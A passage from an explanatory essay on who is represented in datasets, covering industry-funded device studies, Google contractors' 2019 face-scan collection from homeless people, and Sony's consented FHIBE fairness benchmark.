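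Studies of products already on sale are rarely novel enough for leading journals, so they are often left to journals that charge authors a fee, according to Walston and colleagues. They propose shared testing laboratories and partnerships between hospitals and companies, and would welcome more studies paid for by manufacturers. They found no sign that company funding affected whether a study reported results by group, but their estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with company-funded studies having anywhere from about half to nearly double the odds of reporting those results, compared with other studies.

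Recruiting enough people from a small group is far more expensive than adding a table to a paper, so it makes sense to judge a developer's recruitment and disclosure separately. A small company may have a good excuse for not having 139 tuberculosis patients of each sex, but if it has already recorded their sex, it can publish the numbers at almost no cost.

### The burden on the people recruited

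Filling a gap in a dataset means asking the people missing from it for their data. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors working for Google had been collecting face scans from people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, for $5 gift cards. Some workers said managers had told them to rush people through the consent form and describe the scan as a game. Google said it wanted a varied set of faces so that its phones' face unlocking would work for everyone, and it suspended the project after the report.

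The contractors were pursuing a goal that critics of face recognition had called for. The objection was that they sought out people who badly needed the money and, if the workers' accounts are right, misled them about what they were giving away. Those people also took on the privacy risk of a product that many of them couldn't afford.

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants gave informed consent, which they can withdraw, and were paid at least the local minimum wage. They reported their own ancestry and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from the images. The licence restricts use of the images mainly to testing for bias and reducing it.

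Some difficulties remain even with consent and fair pay. A payment that is modest in one country may be hard to refuse in another. People's right to withdraw also means the dataset can change, and a few withdrawals matter most in the smallest groups. FHIBE averages about 24 people per country or area, which is already too few for most comparisons at that level. Sony has shown that a company can collect a varied set of faces for testing with proper consent. Doing the same for the millions of images that developers use for training is much harder, which is one reason so many still take pictures from the web without asking.
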